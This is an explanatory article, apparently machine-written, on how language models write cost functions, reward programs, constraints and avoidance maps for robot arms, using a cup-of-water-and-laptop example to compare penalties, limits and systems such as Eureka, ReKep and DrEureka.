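# Language-model-written cost functions and avoidance maps for robot manipulation

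## Cost functions, constraints and where a language model can write them

A robot that plans or learns its motions needs a cost function, which is a program or formula that gives higher numbers to worse states, actions or paths. Engineers have long written cost functions by hand. Since about 2023, researchers have also had large language models write them, so that a plain-language rule such as "keep the water away from the laptop" changes the path a robot arm takes. In some systems, the model writes executable code. In others, it marks places to avoid on a 3D map, picks from ready-made rules, or assesses the scene directly without writing code.

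### The cup and the laptop

Much of this work uses the same household example, in which an arm has to carry a cup of water across a table with a laptop in the way. The shortest route passes over the laptop. Ordinary collision avoidance accepts this route because it tests only whether the arm or its load would touch something, but a jolt above the laptop would spill water into the keyboard.

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a safety filter on a real robot arm in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*. The filter is software that alters a command just before it would break a limit. A person steered the arm by remote control over a table with a laptop and books while the filter guarded against collisions. The filter prevented every violation when the gripper was empty, but when the gripper held a cup of water, the arm still broke some rule in about 42% of time steps, compared with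 59% without the filter. The figure fell to zero once the filter also enforced common-sense rules about water. The zero counts breaches of rules the system generated itself, so it is evidence that the filter works but little evidence that the rules were the right ones.

The same thing happens in simulation when a planner chooses the path. Lee, Guo and Kavraki (2026), in *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation*, defined a danger region above the laptop, hid it from the planner, and scored each path against it on a scale from 0 to 1. A planner that accounted only for collisions carried the cup directly over the laptop on a 0.68 m path whose worst point scored 0.999. With a cost for spill risk added, the planner took a 0.91 m detour, which lowered the worst score to 0.691 and the average from 0.580 to 0.408. Lee and colleagues attribute this fairly modest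 gain to a danger region that spreads well beyond the laptop's edges. In their other two scenes, a cluster of fragile objects and a hot stove, the average fell to 0.014.

Carrying water over the laptop is dangerous, but Brunke and colleagues let the same arm carry a dry sponge over it freely. A rule like this, which depends on what objects are as well as where they are, is a semantic constraint.

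### Three ways to write one rule

The rule about the cup can take three forms. In simplified Python:

```
def cost(path):
    return length(path) + weight * length_above(path, laptop)

def allowed(cup):
    return not above(cup, laptop)

avoidance_map[cells_above(laptop)] = 1.0
```

The first form adds a penalty to the path length, and `weight` sets how much extra distance the arm will travel to avoid a given amount of risk. In the simulation, the path round the laptop is 0.23 m longer than the path over it. If 0.3 m of the shorter path lies above the laptop, any weight above about 0.77 sends the cup round. If boxes beside the laptop make the way round 2 m long, the weight has to exceed 4.4 to do so, and an arm with a weight of 1 carries the water over the keyboard. Somebody has to choose the weight, and Lee and colleagues used 1,000 throughout after rescaling the risk in each scene.

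The second form is a constraint function, a program that returns whether a state is permissible. A planner cannot violate the constraint to do better on another goal. To define the forbidden space, Brunke and colleagues copy the laptop's measured 3D points, lift the copy out of the arm's reach, and fit a smooth surface around both sets. If boxes block every other route, the planner should now return no path. Seffo, Djuhera and colleagues (2025) contrast this with cost maps in *Don't Do That!*, which tested a simulated wheeled robot. With a cost map, when every route crosses a costly region, a planner that only minimises cost still returns one of them unless someone has set a cap by hand. However, constraints can cause false rejections, because a forbidden region that is too large also blocks safe paths.

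An avoidance map, the third form, divides the space around the robot into small cubes and gives a high cost to those near a hazard. A workspace one metre on each side holds a million one-centimetre cubes. The planner adds up the costs of the cubes that the cup passes through, so a map is a cost function in the form of a lookup table and has the same trade-off with path length. The map can also represent the shape of the dangerous region. For example, the cost can be high in a column above the laptop, fall with distance, and differ from one side to another.

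### One motion, or many trials

A motion planner searches for a low-cost path that meets the constraints, and it runs a new search for each motion. If the user moves the laptop or changes the rule, the next search can account for the change.

Planners differ in the kinds of cost they can accept. *Biconvex Optimization for Smooth Minimum-Time Trajectories around Convex Obstacles* (2026) groups the established ones into two families. Sampling-based planners build a route from random points. They are simple, but their routes tend to be jagged, and limits on speed or smoothness are awkward to add. Trajectory optimisation improves a whole path step by step and takes general costs and constraints, but it can get stuck when obstacles divide the space. The survey *Toward Generalist Neural Motion Planners for Robotic Manipulators* (2026) divides trajectory optimisation methods into those that follow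 the slope of the cost, such as CHOMP, and those that try random variations and need no slope, such as STOMP. This matters for generated code because a plain if-statement at the laptop's edge makes the cost jump there and stay flat on either side, and a flat cost gives slope-following methods no guidance.

Reinforcement learning instead uses the number during training. It trains a policy, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot observes into actions. The robot, or more often a simulated copy, acts by trial and error, and training shifts the policy towards actions that scored well. The score usually comes from a reward function, which is a cost function with the sign reversed. Once training ends, the policy can control the arm without the reward function, so adding a new rule may require more training.

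Rewards are hard to get right. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said that the results were sub-optimal. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, argue that for many applications it is more convenient to state the safety rules separately than to squeeze all desired behaviour into one reward. The standard way to do so is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next, a reward *R*, a cost *C* and a limit *d*. The task is to find the policy π that solves

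$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R_{t}\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}C_{t}\Big]\le d .$$

𝔼 is the average over many runs, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes SafeVLA, which trains a network that turns images and instructions into robot actions, with a separate limit for each kind of safety cost.

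For the cup, let *C* be 1 in each time step that it spends above the laptop and 0 otherwise. The limit applies to the average over runs, so, ignoring the discount, a limit of 2 allows a policy that keeps the cup clear of the laptop in nineteen runs but holds it there for forty steps in the twentieth. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, also criticize the usual way of solving the problem, which subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and adjusts the weight during training. This method again trades reward against cost, and they report that it often leaves some violations or makes the robot overcautious. In theory, a limit of zero rules out such occasional violations, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if practically every run is free of them. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use a zero limit in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*,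 though with simulated agents rather than robot arms.

### What generated code can refer to

All three forms of the rule contain the word `laptop`, and a robot has no laptop in its memory until perception software puts one there. The usual chain has four steps:

1. A camera takes a colour image, and a depth sensor adds the distance to each pixel.
2. An object detector draws a box around whatever best matches the word "laptop".
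3. A segmentation program trims the box to a mask, the set of pixels that belong to the laptop.
4. The software combines the mask with the depths into a point cloud, a set of 3D points on the laptop's visible surface.

*VoxPoser* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) builds its chain in this order and adds a tracker that follows the mask as objects move. The generated code calls the chain by name and gets positions back. Brunke and colleagues divide the image into masks first, merge 50 to 200 images of the scene, and then label each object with the closest match from a fixed list of categories.

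Each step can miss an object or detect one that is not there. Lee and colleagues compared three mask programs on six scenes with 31 objects. The slowest took well over a second per image, missed two objects and produced no spurious masks. The fastest took less than a hundredth of a second and found all 31, but it produced spurious masks in every scene. If a laptop is missed, it gets no cost, however well the language model wrote the rule. The planning results above do not test for these errors, because the simulator supplied the objects' positions and people supplied the labels.

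Some hazards are missing from the data used to compute a cost function. In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, Santos, Li and colleagues (2024) told a real wheeled robot to avoid an area surrounded by caution tape. A planner with only a geometric map reached its goal without hitting anything but drove through the taped area, which its mapping software could not detect. Seffo and colleagues typed a fireplace's position and heat output into the prompt for their simulated wheeled robot, which had no temperature sensor. Training code has the same limit. The rewards in *Eureka* are functions of the variables that the simulator exposes, so they cannot depend on how full a cup is unless a variable records it.

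### Where a model can enter

A language model can write the cost or reward code itself, as in *Eureka*. Supporters hope this will replace much of the manual trial and error that reward design now takes. They also like that an engineer can read and edit the code.

A language model can write code that composes a map, as in *VoxPoser*, where the code looks up the objects and fills in the grid. This is meant to let the model's general knowledge about objects such as vases and laptops guide the robot's motion without new robot data for each task. Because the grid is updated from camera images, the planner could also react when someone moves a vase.

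A language model can either write constraints or select them. Seffo and colleagues have it write a yes-or-no function in Python, while Brunke and colleagues ask it which of 12 spatial relations, such as "above" or "around", are unsafe for a given pair of objects. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, keep a library of safety rules in words. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, describes the scene, and a small trained network picks the rules that apply. Researchers who have the model write constraints hope to let the path be decided by a search algorithm with known guarantees or by a control barrier function, whose sign marks the safe region. Researchers who use selection hope to limit the model's errors to wrong choices among forms that people have already worked out.

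A model can judge a plan or scene directly, without writing code. Wu and colleagues also have a model inspect each finished plan before the arm moves, and the robot calls for human help after three failed inspections. Tayal and Nambi have a VLM rate camera frames on questions such as how near the closest obstacle is, and use the ratings to train a policy. Supporters hope direct judgment will catch dangers that nobody has a formula for, and keep information that would be lost in reducing a judgment about a scene to a few lines of geometry.

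*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a related approach, in which filters take camera views and the constraint as a sentence, without a model-written rule. The filters were tested on simulated arms.

### Three disputed points

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can check generated constraint code before the robot moves. Xue and colleagues test each generated cost function on recorded data. The function must flag every known unsafe example, and the share of safe examples it flags must stay within a set range. If a function fails, the model tries again. Their unsafe set holds at most 100 examples, and part of the disagreement is over how far such a test applies to situations missing from the data.

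A language model must also turn knowledge into numbers. It may correctly state that water ruins laptops and still write a weight of 1 where the scene needs 5. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026) tests whether risk affects a robot's motion by comparing how cautiously it moves near high-risk and low-risk obstacles under otherwise matched conditions. Its robots navigate homes, so the evidence applies to robot arms only by analogy.

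The last dispute is over unusual scenes. Lee and colleagues put a shelf between the cup and the laptop, where it would catch a spill. The rule "never above the laptop" still forbids carrying the cup over the shelf, although the shelf removes most of the danger that justified the rule.

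## Cost and reward code for training a robot policy

A rule about cups and laptops can influence a trained policy only through the rewards it collects during training, and reading a reward program seldom reveals what a robot will learn from it. In *Eureka*, Ma and colleagues note that the same reward can work well with one learning algorithm and badly with another, or even with the same algorithm at different settings. They therefore had a language model write many reward programs and chose among them by training results. A bad program wastes only computing time under this approach, but the score that ranks the programs has to be right, because the search has no other way to tell a good program from a bad one.

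### How Eureka searches for a reward

The search repeats a cycle of five steps:

1. The prompt combines a short task description with the simulator's source code, minus any reward function already in it. A script trims the code to the parts that define the robot's state and actions, so the model can see which variables exist, such as fingertip positions.
2. The model writes 16 reward programs independently of one another. Some crash, but in every task that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 ran.
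3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy in simulation on each program that runs.
4. A fitness score, which people wrote beforehand, measures how well each policy does the task and so ranks the programs.
5. The model receives the winning program with a written summary of its training, and writes 16 revisions.

Ma and colleagues ran five rounds and restarted the whole search five times, which comes to 400 programs per task.

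The summary is included because a fitness score shows that a program failed but not why. Each program must return its separate terms as well as their total, and software logs every term at intervals during training. The prompt also tells the model to write a completely new program if the success rate stays near zero, and to rescale any term much larger than the others. If a term hardly changes, training is not improving it, and the model should consider rescaling, rewriting or dropping it.

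### The 2023 results

The test covered 29 tasks with ten kinds of simulated robot. Nine tasks came with the Isaac Gym simulator, including a four-legged robot that walks and an arm that opens a cabinet. The other 20 used a pair of simulated human-like hands for jobs such as passing an object across or removing a bottle cap. Eureka's rewards did at least as well as those written by human experts on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones, or 83% of the total. The paper's abstract gives 83% as the share of tasks on which Eureka outperformed the experts, so that figure appears to include ties. The average improvement, on a normalised scale, was 52%.

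The comparison was biased in both directions. Engineers had tuned the training settings to suit the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka chose its reward program from hundreds of candidates using the same score that was later used in the comparison, while the human rewards were used as written.

Ma and colleagues also adapted Language to Rewards, an earlier system for planning motions. In their version, the model fills in a template that describes the desired motion, then turns the description into calls to ready-made reward functions. They built those functions from parts of the human rewards where they could, which should have helped. The system did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but far worse on tasks with robot hands. It did worse than even Eureka's first round, when both had tried 16 programs. For pouring from a kettle, it could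 reward only closeness between various pairs of the kettle, the bucket and the hands, and the trained policy succeeded 7% of the time.

When the model received only the fitness scores and no log of the separate reward terms, the average result on the Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%. Writing 32 programs at once did worse than writing 16 and then revising the best, so the benefit of feedback did not come only from extra attempts. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 made the results worse, but they still matched those from human-written rewards on most Isaac tasks.

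On the Isaac tasks, Eureka's rewards were mostly only weakly correlated with the human-written ones, and the correlation weakened as tasks got harder. In a few cases the correlation was negative, yet Eureka's policy still scored much better than the one trained on the human reward. An engineer therefore cannot vet a generated reward just by checking that it resembles a familiar one.

### What later systems changed

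These results come from a 2023 version of GPT-4. Most later methods still revise the code after training, but change who gives the feedback, how many policies the search must train, or who writes the score.

In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a person gives the feedback by watching videos of the trained policy and typing what is wrong, without seeing any code. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised success from zero to nearly 100% when the first prompt included a worked example from another task. The gain was smaller without the example. Without human comments, the generated rewards roughly matched or beat expert ones on 13 of 17 simulated manipulation tasks. Policies for picking up and stacking cubes also worked on a real arm.

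Training a policy for every candidate is the largest expense. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, reduced it with a system called CARD, which tests each revised program on recorded attempts before any new training. If *r̄*(τ) is the average reward per step that the program gives to an attempt τ, the program passes when

$$\min_{\tau\,\in\,\text{successes}}\bar r(\tau)\;>\;\max_{\tau\,\in\,\text{failures}}\bar r(\tau).$$

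CARD accepts a reward program that puts enough of the attempts in the right order, with a threshold of 0.8. A program that fails goes back to the model without a training run. On 12 simulated manipulation tasks, CARD matched or beat expert rewards on ten, and it used about 14,000 tokens per task, compared with 663,000 for Eureka. After a third round of revision, results dropped considerably on two tasks. The team suspects the model kept changing a reward that was already good.

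ROSKA (2024) also reduces training, by starting each new policy from a mixture of the previous best policy and random weights, so that the robot does not have to relearn everything for each new reward.

Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, examined how much information such searches discard. In one tree-search method, 77% of 684 candidate programs neither improved on the best score nor appeared in any later prompt. Their system, ARBO, keeps every program, training log and error message in files, and a coding agent looks through them before writing the next batch. With 128 programs per task, ARBO averaged 91.8% success on ten of the two-handed tasks, against 79.2% for Eureka. Eureka was the best of the five older methods tested, ahead of several published after it. ARBO depends on a capable model, and a model without reasoning ability gained almost nothing.

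People still had to write the fitness score in all of these searches. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) had the model write the score too. Their system, LEARN-Opt, takes a description of the robot and the task, writes three different measures of success, and chooses the best candidate by a vote among them. It needs no source code. Its best run out of ten was comparable to or better than Eureka's best on five simulated tasks, one of which was an arm opening a cabinet. The average run of both systems was worse than the simulator's default reward on every task. The experiment used a small, cheap model and only eight candidates per round, so it does not overturn the 2023 results, but it shows how much a single search can depend on luck.

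### Adding a safety term

A reward program for carrying the cup could be as short as this:

```
def reward(cup, last_cup, goal):
    progress = distance(last_cup, goal) - distance(cup, goal)
    at_goal = 1.0 if distance(cup, goal) < 0.02 else 0.0
    return progress + at_goal
```

The robot receives this reward at every time step. `progress` is the distance in metres that the cup has moved towards its target since the last step. It lets an untrained arm start learning before it has ever reached the goal. Without such a term, successes can be too rare for learning to start. When Li and colleagues trained policies on the success signal alone, the average success rate was 1.4%. `at_goal` adds one point for each step that the cup spends within 2 cm of its target, so reaching the target sooner gives a higher total reward.

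Suppose an attempt lasts 100 steps. The route over the laptop takes 40 steps, 12 of them above the laptop, and leaves 60 steps at the goal. The route around it takes 55 steps and leaves 45. Both routes earn the same total progress points because they start and end in the same places. If later rewards are not discounted, the policy earns 15 more points by carrying the water over the laptop.

A safety term changes the last line:

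```
    over_laptop = 1.0 if above(cup, laptop) else 0.0
    return progress + at_goal - weight * over_laptop
```

The detour now pays if 12 times the weight exceeds 15, which means a weight above 1.25. But the policy can also change its speed. If the arm can sprint across the laptop in 6 steps, and the bends in the detour prevent it from sprinting there, the totals without the progress points are:

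| Weight | Over the laptop | Sprint over the laptop | Round the laptop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 60 | 66 | 45 |
| 1 | 48 | 60 | 45 |
| 2 | 36 | 54 | 45 |
| 4 | 12 | 42 | 45 |

The cost term penalizes time spent above the laptop, so the policy can reduce its penalty by crossing faster instead of going around. A weight of 2 looks sufficient only until the policy learns to do this, and moving fast is also the most likely way to spill the water. The detour becomes the best choice only when the weight is above 3.5.

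Very large penalty weights also cause problems. An untrained arm moves almost at random, so it may be penalized many times before it first reaches the goal, and learn to keep the cup still. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) warn in *DrEureka* that a safety term that outweighs the others can make a robot far too cautious.

In an example from Xie and colleagues, the task is to push a chair to a marked spot, and a user can comment that the chair should stay standing. The program they show replaces the bonus for good progress with a penalty of 5 once the chair tilts by 36 degrees or more. The user mentioned neither the threshold nor the penalty.

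### What ranking by task success leaves out

The search can select a program with no safety term. Suppose one candidate has no term for avoiding the laptop, and its policy delivers the cup in every attempt. Another includes the term with a weight of 4, and its policy takes the detour but runs out of time in 3% of attempts. A fitness score that counts deliveries ranks the first program higher, so all 16 revisions in the next round start from it. Even if both policies delivered every cup, the score would not rank the safer one higher.

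The fitness scores in *Eureka* have gaps of this kind. In one two-handed task, the robot should pour water from a kettle into a bucket. The score records a success when the kettle's spout is within 0.05 units of the bucket, and does not check whether any water reached the bucket. All six search methods that Li and colleagues compared exceeded 95% on this task, but a score of this kind would not change if the policy spilled half the water.

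The feedback can also lead the language model to remove a safety term from the program. If the laptop is out of the way in most training scenes, `over_laptop` is almost always zero. In the log, it looks like a term that training cannot improve, and Eureka prompts the model to consider dropping such terms.

CARD's test can reject a reward for being strict. It sorts recorded attempts into successes and failures by whether the robot finished the task, so an attempt that carried water over the laptop counts as a success. With a weight of 6, that attempt earns 60 points at the goal and loses 72 above the laptop, which leaves it below zero even with the progress points. A failed attempt in which the cup never moved earns zero. The strict reward therefore ranks the failure above the success, which CARD's test treats as an error, although the laptop's owner would rank them the same way.

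One remedy is to measure more than success. *EvoNav* (2026), a system for robot navigation rather than arms, gives the model several measures for each candidate so that it can work on specific weaknesses. LEARN-Opt could in principle write a safety measure, but its task descriptions were single sentences, such as an instruction to open the cabinet door, and mentioned no hazards.

### Safety instructions in the prompt

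*DrEureka* tested the simpler remedy of asking for safety in the prompt. Ma and colleagues had noticed that a robot in simulation can often raise its score by straining its motors or moving unnaturally. The search then favours programs without terms that discourage such behaviour, and the resulting policies may fail on real hardware.

Their main test used a real four-legged robot, not an arm. In the plain prompt, they asked only for a reward that would make the robot run forward at 2 m/s. In the longer prompt, they added that the policy would control a real robot, that its body should stay level at a height of 0.34 m, and that its legs should move smoothly and keep away from their joint limits. On a 5-metre track, the policy from the longer prompt averaged 1.21 m/s, while the policy from the plain prompt did not move forward.

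Neither of these policies was trained with domain randomisation, the other half of the method, which varies friction, mass and other physical properties during training so that the policy can cope with a real robot and floor. With it, the average speed rose to 1.66 m/s, compared with 1.32 m/s for a reward and randomisation settings designed by people. The safety wording seems to account for most of the improvement. However, the evidence is narrow because only the winning program from each prompt's search was tested, and another search might have produced a better or worse one.

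The longer prompt changed the candidate programs but not the rule for ranking them. If nearly every candidate contains a smoothness term, the winner probably does too. This approach works for hazards that someone thought to mention in the prompt.

People also did part of the reward design by supplying some of the numbers. For the same robot's task of balancing on a yoga ball, the prompt told the model to keep the safety terms small and to give motor torque a weight near 0.00001, because the simulator reports torque as a large number.

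Safety wording did not make every policy safe. In a test with a real robot hand, the average *DrEureka* policy turned a cube 4.67 radians, compared with 3.24 for the human-designed policy, but it held on to the cube for only 16.3 of the 20 seconds, while the human-designed policy never dropped it. In all these tests, the instructions concerned the robot's own movements and the object it was handling or standing on. None told the robot to keep away from something else in the room, as the laptop rule does.

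### Shortcuts in generated rewards

Some flaws are visible in the code. Ma and colleagues print a program for turning an object in a robot hand, with the changes that the model made during the search. The first version added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so the hand earned more by moving its fingers away. A later version corrected this. The model then added a penalty for spinning the object too fast, which is zero up to a speed of 0.5 and above that is

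$$0.2\,e^{-5(\text{speed}-0.5)} .$$

The exponent has the wrong sign for a penalty. The policy loses almost 0.2 points per step just above the threshold but only about 0.001 at a speed of 1.5, so it can avoid most of the penalty by spinning the object faster. Ma and colleagues present this term as an example of the model adding a useful new kind of term. The mistake supports the argument that engineers can inspect generated code, since anyone who puts two speeds into the formula will find it. It also shows that code may not do what a sensible name such as `angular_velocity_penalty` suggests. A fitness score that counts successful turns may not reveal the error, because an object that spins too fast can still end up facing the right way.

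The same papers include measured cases of policies that benefit when a generated reward requires less than the designer intended. Xie and colleagues found that one generated reward for opening a door, which left out the final stage of steadying the door, led to faster learning than the expert's reward. Another, for turning a tap, made success easier by letting the robot push with one side of its gripper. Neither shortcut is necessarily dangerous.

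Cardenoso and Caarls found that a search can also exploit the random seed, the number that determines the chance events in training. Each search in their study trained its policies from one fixed seed, and some winning rewards, including ones for a small drone and for the cabinet-opening arm, did much better with that seed than with four new ones. This may not matter to an engineer who needs only one good policy, but one who plans to reuse the reward to train another robot should test it with new seeds first.

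People who judge the motion themselves may disagree with the score. In *Eureka*, a simulated humanoid had to run as fast as possible. Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic summaries with written human comments and showed 20 people videos of both results. A large majority preferred the policy trained with human comments, which ran a little slower but had a steadier gait.

Success rates do not measure how common these shortcuts are, because a shortcut that finishes the task counts as a success. The text logs also give little evidence of them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ARBO receives only scores, term values and error messages, so it cannot detect a policy that earns a high score with unnatural movements.

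### Model-written safety costs

The model can also write the safety cost as its own function, separate from the task reward. *E2CFD* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) searches for such functions. The model receives a description of the task, the safety requirement and the original reward and cost code. It writes several cost functions, and people add some rough ones. A compiler then catches syntax errors, and a human reviewer removes functions that contradict the safety requirement.

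The search briefly trains a policy with each surviving function and scores the function. It then adds the functions, weighted by their scores, into one combined cost, which it gives to the model as the starting point for the next round. Stopping training early saves time but may misjudge functions that work well only later in training.

Wang and colleagues also describe a fitness score that takes safety into account. If *J*<sub>R</sub> is a policy's total reward, *J*<sub>C</sub> its total cost and *d* the highest cost allowed, then

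$$F(\pi)=\begin{cases}J_R & \text{if } J_C\le d,\\ -n & \text{if } J_C>d,\end{cases}$$

where *n* is a very large number. A policy that breaks the limit loses to any policy that keeps it, however well it does the task. This would stop a program that ignores the laptop from winning, provided that *J*<sub>C</sub> comes from an independent measurement. If the search measured each policy with the candidate's own cost function, a candidate that left out the laptop would report no violations.

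The experiments tested a single task, in which a simulated point robot, not an arm, had to reach a goal on a flat surface without touching hazardous areas. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot reached the goal every time but averaged 0.22 contacts with hazards per attempt. With the generated cost, it still reached the goal every time and made no contacts, but training took 1.6 times as long. Scoring the candidates early cut the extra training time to 8%, but the robot then averaged 0.023 contacts per attempt.

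The model also wrote the score for ranking the cost functions, and the choice of score affected the results. With a second version of the score, and with scoring left until late in training, the robot reached the goal in only 87% of attempts. The hazards never moved, so a cost function could succeed by fitting one layout. The results do not show that the method would work with a laptop that someone moves each day.

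### Why a limit differs from a penalty

Wang and colleagues generate the cost separately but add it to the reward as a penalty before training, so their experiments provide little evidence about how a generated cost would work with an enforced limit. They did compare their penalty, which had gone through a search, with five algorithms that enforce a limit on the benchmark's own cost, which had not. On the one task in this comparison, when the limit was zero, their method came closest to having no violations, and some of the others could no longer do the task.

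A penalty weight that prevents unsafe behavior can stop working when the rest of the reward changes. In the cup example, a weight of 4 was enough to send the arm round the laptop. Suppose an engineer, or the model in its next revision, doubles the points for each step at the goal. The sprint over the laptop now earns 132 points minus a penalty of 24, which leaves 108, while the detour earns 90. The arm therefore carries water over the laptop again, even though the safety term is unchanged, and the weight would have to exceed 7 to prevent it. A limit of zero steps above the laptop keeps the same meaning however many points the goal earns, which is an advantage in a search that rewrites the other terms every round.

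When an algorithm enforces a limit by adjusting the penalty's weight, with λ as the current weight and η setting how fast it changes, the update after each round is

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d)\bigr).$$

The weight λ rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy stays below it. In an example with the original reward, λ starts at 0, η is 0.25 and the limit is 2 steps above the laptop. As a simplification, the policy learns whichever route currently earns most in each round. The sprint spends 6 steps above the laptop, so λ rises by 1 each round and reaches 4 after four rounds, when the arm switches to the detour. The cost is now 2 below the limit, so λ falls by 0.5 each round. After two rounds it is 3, and the arm sprints over the laptop again. With a limit of zero, λ would not fall after the switch, because the detour has zero cost.

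In both versions the arm spends several rounds carrying water over the laptop before the weight is high enough. That does no harm in simulation, but it would on a real table. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy may break its limits while the weight is still adapting, and that physical systems often need further safeguards during and after training. Constrained Policy Optimization, a 2017 method by Achiam and colleagues, avoids waiting for a weight to adapt by estimating how each policy update will affect the cost and restricting the update so that the estimate stays within the limit. The method is harder to program, and it depends on the estimate being accurate.

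The robot-control method in *PPO-EAL* (2026) sets a separate limit for each cost. With separate limits, a policy cannot make up for carrying water over a laptop by being especially careful with a vase, as it could if one penalty added the two costs together.

A separate cost function is easier for a language model to write. Xue and colleagues ask only for a function that returns 1 for an unsafe situation and 0 for a safe one, and tell the model to be cautious by also flagging near misses. The model no longer has to weigh the penalty for a wet laptop against the reward for reaching the goal. The function must still include the laptop. Otherwise, it will return 0 even when the cup is directly above the keyboard, and the policy will meet any limit set on the cost.

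## Cost code for planning a single motion

A motion planner can use a cost function as soon as it is written, so several groups have dropped training altogether. A language model writes a cost function for one instruction in one scene, an optimiser searches for a motion that keeps the cost low, and the arm can start moving within seconds.

*ReKep* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared this approach with a policy trained on 100 demonstrations, using a simulated tea-pouring task. The trained policy succeeded in 93% of trials with object positions it had seen in training, 31% with new positions and 14% with new objects. The planner with model-written costs used no demonstrations and succeeded in 75%, 68% and 72% of trials in the same three conditions.

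### Filling in a fixed menu

An early system gave the model little freedom. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, wrote a menu of cost terms by hand, and GPT-4 chose among them and set their numbers. Apart from the sign, since they write it as a reward, the cost at each time step is

$$C(s,a)=\sum_i w_i\,n_i\bigl(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\bigr).$$

Here *s* is the state and *a* is the action. Each *r*<sub>i</sub> measures the gap between the current state and a target ψ<sub>i</sub>, *n*<sub>i</sub> turns that gap into a nonnegative penalty, and *w*<sub>i</sub> is the term's weight. If an apple should be at a height of 0.5 m and is at 0.3 m, the gap is 0.2 m, and a squared penalty is 0.04 before weighting.

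The model fills in a template in words before it writes the function calls, as in the version that Ma and colleagues compared with *Eureka*. When Yu and colleagues left out the template, the code for opening a drawer often rewarded an open drawer but had no term for bringing the hand to the handle.

The optimiser uses model predictive control. It simulates command sequences a short way into the future, sends the robot the first command of the best sequence, and plans again from the new state. A user can watch the motion and correct it in conversation. For example, teaching a simulated four-legged robot to moonwalk took four instructions, the last of which explained that a moonwalk goes backwards.

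Yu and colleagues tested their system on 17 simulated tasks, nine with the four-legged robot and eight with an arm that had a human-like hand. It solved 90% of them, compared with 50% for a system in which the language model called ready-made skills. They also demonstrated pushing and grasping on a real arm.

The menu limits which safety rules the model can express. For the arm, the terms bring two things together, turn or lift an object, or open and close a joint. The model can specify a cup angle, but no term keeps the cup away from anything, and the prompt forbids new functions. Someone would have to add an avoidance term before the model could use the laptop rule. Yu and colleagues similarly added a hand-written term that penalises high gripper and joint speeds, because the optimiser had found movements too fast for the real arm.

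### Sub-goal costs and path costs

In ReKep, the model writes the cost terms itself. A vision program proposes keypoints, which are 3D points on objects, such as a teapot's handle and spout. Software numbers them on the camera image, and GPT-4o writes short Python functions that refer to them by number. A tracker supplies their coordinates 20 times a second while the arm moves, so the model does not need them. Each function returns a number, and zero or less means the desired relation holds.

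The model also divides the task into stages and writes two kinds of function for each stage. A sub-goal cost applies only at the end of the stage, while a path cost applies to every state along the way. Pouring tea has three stages:

| Stage | Sub-goal cost | Path cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp the teapot | Gripper at the handle | None |
| Line it up with the cup | Spout 10 cm above the cup | Teapot upright |
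| Pour | Spout 5 cm above the cup and tilted | Spout directly above the cup |

Safety rules are usually path costs because they apply throughout the motion. A teapot, for example, can spill anywhere between the start and the goal. If the model made "upright" a sub-goal cost, the arm could carry the teapot on its side and straighten it on arrival without penalty.

Huang and colleagues call these functions constraints, but their optimiser multiplies the returned values by large weights and adds them to its other costs, so in practice they are cost functions. People wrote the remaining terms, including collision avoidance and path length, and Huang and colleagues tell the model in the prompt that it need not consider collisions. The model's code therefore adds to basic collision avoidance, which treats a laptop like any other solid object.

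### Keeping a cup upright

Suppose keypoint 3 is near the base of a cup and keypoint 4 is on the rim directly above it. A path cost that allows up to 10 degrees of tilt could be:

```
def stage2_path_cost(keypoints):
    axis = keypoints[4] - keypoints[3]   # from base to rim
    cos_tilt = axis[2] / np.linalg.norm(axis)
    return np.cos(np.radians(10)) - cos_tilt
```

`axis[2]` is the vertical component of the line from base to rim. Dividing it by the line's length gives the cosine of the tilt, which is 1 when the cup is upright and falls as it leans, reaching 0.985 at 10 degrees.

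| Tilt | Cosine | Cost | What the optimiser does |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 5° | 0.996 | −0.011 | Adds no penalty and leaves the tilt alone |
| 40° | 0.766 | 0.219 | Adds a penalty and turns the cup back towards 10° |

At 40 degrees, each small turn towards upright lowers the cost, so the optimiser has a slope to follow. The penalty reaches zero at 10 degrees, so straightening the cup further does not reduce it.

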